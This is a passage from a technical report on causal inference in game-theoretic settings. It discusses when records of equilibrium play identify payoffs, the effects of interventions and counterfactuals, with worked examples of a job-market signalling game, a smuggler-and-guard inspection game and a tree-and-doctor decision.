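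This also holds for other numbers. If a share p of workers is hard-working, the same equilibrium exists whenever p is above 1/3, and the forced worker's expected payoff is 5q − 2 + p. The gap would also remain after a small change in the payoffs.

The game has a known graph and no hidden common causes, so it fails only the product formula's last condition, that every relevant combination occurs. An ordinary model can fail this condition too, but there we can often hope to see a rare combination if we wait. In this game, workers have a reason to avoid the choice missing from the data, so more years of the same equilibrium would produce no graduates to study.

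If a few workers went to university by mistake, the firm's treatment of them would reveal q. Assuming that the firm prepares sensibly for mistakes isn't enough to determine q, because the firm will plan to hire mistaken graduates if it expects more than a third to be hard-working, and to reject them if it expects fewer.

In the equilibrium where some workers attend university, the records include both graduates and non-graduates. They show that the firm hires every graduate, so it would also hire a worker who was secretly sent to university. An analyst who did not know the payoffs would still have to find out how much attending university itself lowers a lazy worker's payoff, because no lazy worker attends.

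### Records that reveal something about payoffs

Best responses can also make records more informative than they would be in an ordinary model. In the example of Alice, Bob and the tree, Bob calls the doctor whenever the tree is sick, so the records contain no cases of a sick tree without the doctor. In the recorded cases, 30% of sick trees die with the doctor's help. In an ordinary model with these records, the death rate of sick trees without the doctor could be anything from 0 to 1.

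But suppose we know that Bob gains 10 if the tree lives and that the doctor costs him 4. He would pay only if the visit reduced the chance of death by at least 0.4. By this report's own calculation, the death rate without the doctor must therefore be at least 0.7 (it was 0.9 in the example). Bob's choice narrows the range of possible rates but doesn't determine the exact one, since he would make the same choice at any rate from 0.7 to 1.

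Players who randomise can reveal more, because they randomise only between equally good choices. In the smuggler game, the guard inspects half the time, and at that rate the smuggler is willing to carry either contraband or nothing. So his gain from getting contraband through must equal his loss from being caught with it. An analyst who knows the rules but not the smuggler's payoffs can work this out from the inspection rate.

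The analyst still can't tell how large the gain and the loss are. Suppose we multiply all the smuggler's payoffs by 10, because he carries a more valuable load. He now gains or loses 10 with contraband, so an inspection rate of 1/2 still leaves him indifferent. The guard's payoffs have not changed, so the smuggler still has to carry contraband half the time to keep her indifferent. The two games produce the same play.

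Now let the government announce a fine of 1 for contraband found in an inspection. The smuggler pays it to the treasury, so the guard's payoffs stay the same. If the inspection rate is r, the smuggler is indifferent in the original game when

(1 − r) × 1 − r × 2 = 0

which gives r = 1/3. In the game with larger stakes, the condition is

(1 − r) × 10 − r × 11 = 0

and r = 10/21, or about 0.48. Both calculations are this report's own.

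The fine lowers the inspection rate because the smuggler has more to lose, and fewer inspections are enough to make him indifferent. He still carries contraband half the time, since his smuggling rate depends on the guard's payoffs.

| Smuggler's stakes | Inspection rate now | With a fine of 1 | If his loss when caught doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ten times larger | 1/2 | 10/21 | 1/3 |

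Game theorists usually treat multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number as a change of units. Here it changes the result because the fine stays at 1, and a fine of 1 matters less to someone with a more valuable load. If we multiply the stakes by any positive number k, the inspection rate with the fine is k/(2k + 1), which can be anything between 0 and 1/2. The records are the same for every k, so we couldn't remove the gap by setting aside a few exceptional games.

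The last column describes a law that doubles the smuggler's loss when caught. The law would lower the inspection rate to 1/3 whatever the stakes, so the analyst can predict the new rate from the records and the assumption that the players best-respond, without an experiment. A modeller who treated the guard's behaviour as a fixed equation would wrongly expect the rate to stay at 1/2.

This does not contradict Bareinboim and colleagues' conclusion that answering a question requires knowledge from the question's rung or a higher one. The assumption that players choose best responses after a change in the rules is itself a claim about what happens under an intervention, and it takes the place of the experiment.

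The fine also reveals a gap within rung two. Suppose we run every experiment that takes the players by surprise, such as secretly sending the smuggler south with contraband. The guard keeps her strategy, so she inspects him half the time in both games, and we learn nothing about the stakes. Post-policy experiments on actions therefore cannot tell us the effect of a fine that the players know about. One trial of an announced fine would be enough, because if the inspection rate fell to 1/3, we would know that k is 1 and could predict that a fine of 2 would lower the rate to 1/4.

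### From experiments to counterfactuals

The guard's three ways of tossing coins fit the second half of the proof almost exactly. Under a daily order, both posts inspect on half the days and neither does on the other half. These two kinds of days are like the patients who always or never recover. Moving a share ε of all days from each half to days when only one post inspects gives the separate-coins case at ε = 1/4 and the single-patrol case at ε = 1/2.

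Equilibrium doesn't restrict ε, and small changes to the payoffs don't close the gap, since the guard still has to randomise on both roads if the smuggler uses them both. Suppose contraband were worth nine times what the smuggler loses when caught, so that the guard had to inspect him 90% of the time. Both posts would then inspect on the same day at least 80% of the time, and the counterfactual probability would be between 8/9 and 1. The range shrinks to a single number only when inspection is certain.

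Hammond and colleagues' convention of independent random choices sets ε at 1/4, which no experiment within the game could verify.

Chance events can also leave counterfactuals undetermined, even if no player randomises. Suppose a sick tree survives with probability 0.7 if the doctor comes and 0.1 if he doesn't. The visit must then save between 60% and 70% of sick trees. If Bob calls the doctor for a sick tree and it lives, the probability that it would have died without the doctor is therefore between 6/7 and 1. The players' best responses depend only on the survival rates, so the swap in the proof works for this game as it does for the hospital.

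The job-market game has neither source of uncertainty. Chance decides only whether the worker is hard-working, and nothing in the game affects that. The firm may randomise when it meets a graduate or when it meets a non-graduate, but never in both cases, and only hard-working workers randomise about attending. So if the background variables are independent and we know the graph, we can work out every counterfactual about surprise interventions from surprise experiments. This remains true if we change the payoffs slightly. The gap between rungs two and three in games therefore depends on where the uncertainty lies, and a whole range of games can have no gap.

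### Natural actions and the game tree

We saw that two environments can have the same table of average payoffs for the prisoners but different payoffs for prisoners who follow their hunches. In *Sequential Causal Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim prove a similar result for every finite game tree in which each player has a real choice somewhere. Given such a tree and one of its Nash equilibria, they construct two causal games that both match the tree when players choose their actions deliberately. If the players take their natural actions instead, each gets less than their equilibrium payoff in the first game and more in the second.

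The construction adds a hidden random draw at each point where a player has to choose. The draw selects one of the available actions, and the player's natural action is to do whatever it selects. Each player's payoff also gains an extra term:

α × (1 if the action matches the draw, 0 otherwise − the probability of drawing that action)

Let q(a) be the probability of drawing action a. A player who ignores the draw and chooses a matches it with probability q(a), so the extra term averages zero. A player who acts naturally always matches the draw, so the term averages α × (1 − Σ q(a)²), which has the same sign as α. By choosing a large enough positive or negative α, Maiti and Bareinboim move the natural payoff above or below the equilibrium payoff.

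In the example of repeated matching pennies, only player 1 has the extra term. Her hidden draw is heads or tails with even odds. If she deliberately ignores it, she still averages 0 in equilibrium. If she acts naturally, she averages 0.5 per round when α is 1 and −0.5 when α is −1.

This example belongs to a second theorem, for Markov games, in which play moves between states. In the theorem's proof, the natural action copies an equilibrium strategy, so the extra term vanishes if player 1's strategy never randomises. Maiti and Bareinboim acknowledge in a footnote that the strict inequalities then fail. They could avoid the problem by using the random draws from their first proof instead.

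The result is consistent with the rule that each rung contains the ones below it. Complete knowledge of rung two includes what happens when we change nothing, which Ibeling and Icard call the empty intervention. It should therefore settle the payoff of natural behaviour, which belongs to rung one. But a game tree leaves out the empty intervention, because it gives payoffs only for actions that players set deliberately.

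The casino's inspectors made the same omission, because they tested only machines assigned at random and ignored gamblers who chose for themselves. The theorem therefore shows that a game tree describes rung two incompletely, not that rung one contains anything rung two lacks.

Unlike the causal hierarchy theorem, which allows exceptions of measure zero, this theorem covers every game tree. But it concerns only the payoffs from natural actions. It doesn't address whether records of play determine the effect of a new rule, or whether experiments determine counterfactuals about a particular play.

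### What players reveal when they adapt

Conversely, players who adapt to changes may reveal the causal structure around them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind for a single agent whose decision does not affect the other variables that matter to its payoff. An experimenter changes the environment in many ways, and the agent makes the best decision each time. For almost all such problems, these decisions suffice to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of the variables that influence the agent's payoff. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate.

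This report's own example of such a reconstruction is a version of the job-market game without universities. The firm hires everybody if more than a third of applicants are hard-working, and otherwise hires nobody. We know its payoffs but not the share p of hard-working applicants. Suppose we replace a growing share of applicants with people known to be lazy, and tell the firm each time. If it stops hiring once we have replaced a third of them, then p × 2/3 = 1/3, so we can infer, without observing any worker's type, that p was 1/2.

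Each replacement is an intervention, and the firm's response to it is rung-two data. Richens and Everitt therefore do not derive rung two from rung one, so their result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. If we had just watched the firm hire everybody under the original conditions, we would have learned only that p is at least 1/3. Their reconstruction also stops at rung two, because a graph with probabilities doesn't determine how the same individual would have fared under different conditions.

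With several players, one player's adaptation may hide what another player's adaptation reveals. Suppose we bring universities back and replace enough applicants that fewer than a third are hard-working. In one equilibrium, every hard-working worker attends, along with enough lazy workers that exactly a third of graduates are hard-working. The firm hires 40% of graduates and no one else. A graduate's expected gain from a job is then 2, which equals a lazy worker's cost of attending.

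The firm follows this same rule whether 10% or 30% of applicants are hard-working, so an analyst can no longer infer the share from the firm's strategy. The analyst would have to study the workers' choices as well. Three times as many people attend university as are hard-working, so attendance is 30% in the first case and 90% in the second. In another equilibrium, no one attends and the firm hires nobody, and an analyst could not infer the share from those records at all.

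### What a theorem for games would need

Neither Hammond and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues list a hierarchy theorem for games among their contributions.

Such a theorem would have to fix the graph and the assumption about how players choose, and let the payoffs and the probabilities of chance events vary. It would also have to specify what the analyst can observe. If the analyst could see the smuggler's payoffs, for example, the effect of the fine would follow from the rules. The theorem would need to separate experiments that players know about from those that take them by surprise, because we cannot always predict the results of one kind from the other. It would also need a definition of collapse that works when a question has a different answer in each equilibrium.

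The proof would then have to find pairs of games that produce the same data and give different answers, as the original proof does for models. In a game, the players' strategies must also remain an equilibrium after the change. Rescaling the smuggler's payoffs and rearranging the guard's coins both meet this condition. The first half of the original proof often violates it by replacing causal effects with a common cause. If the doctor's visit did nothing for the tree, and sick trees died 30% of the time, the records would look the same, but Bob would have no reason to pay for the visit.
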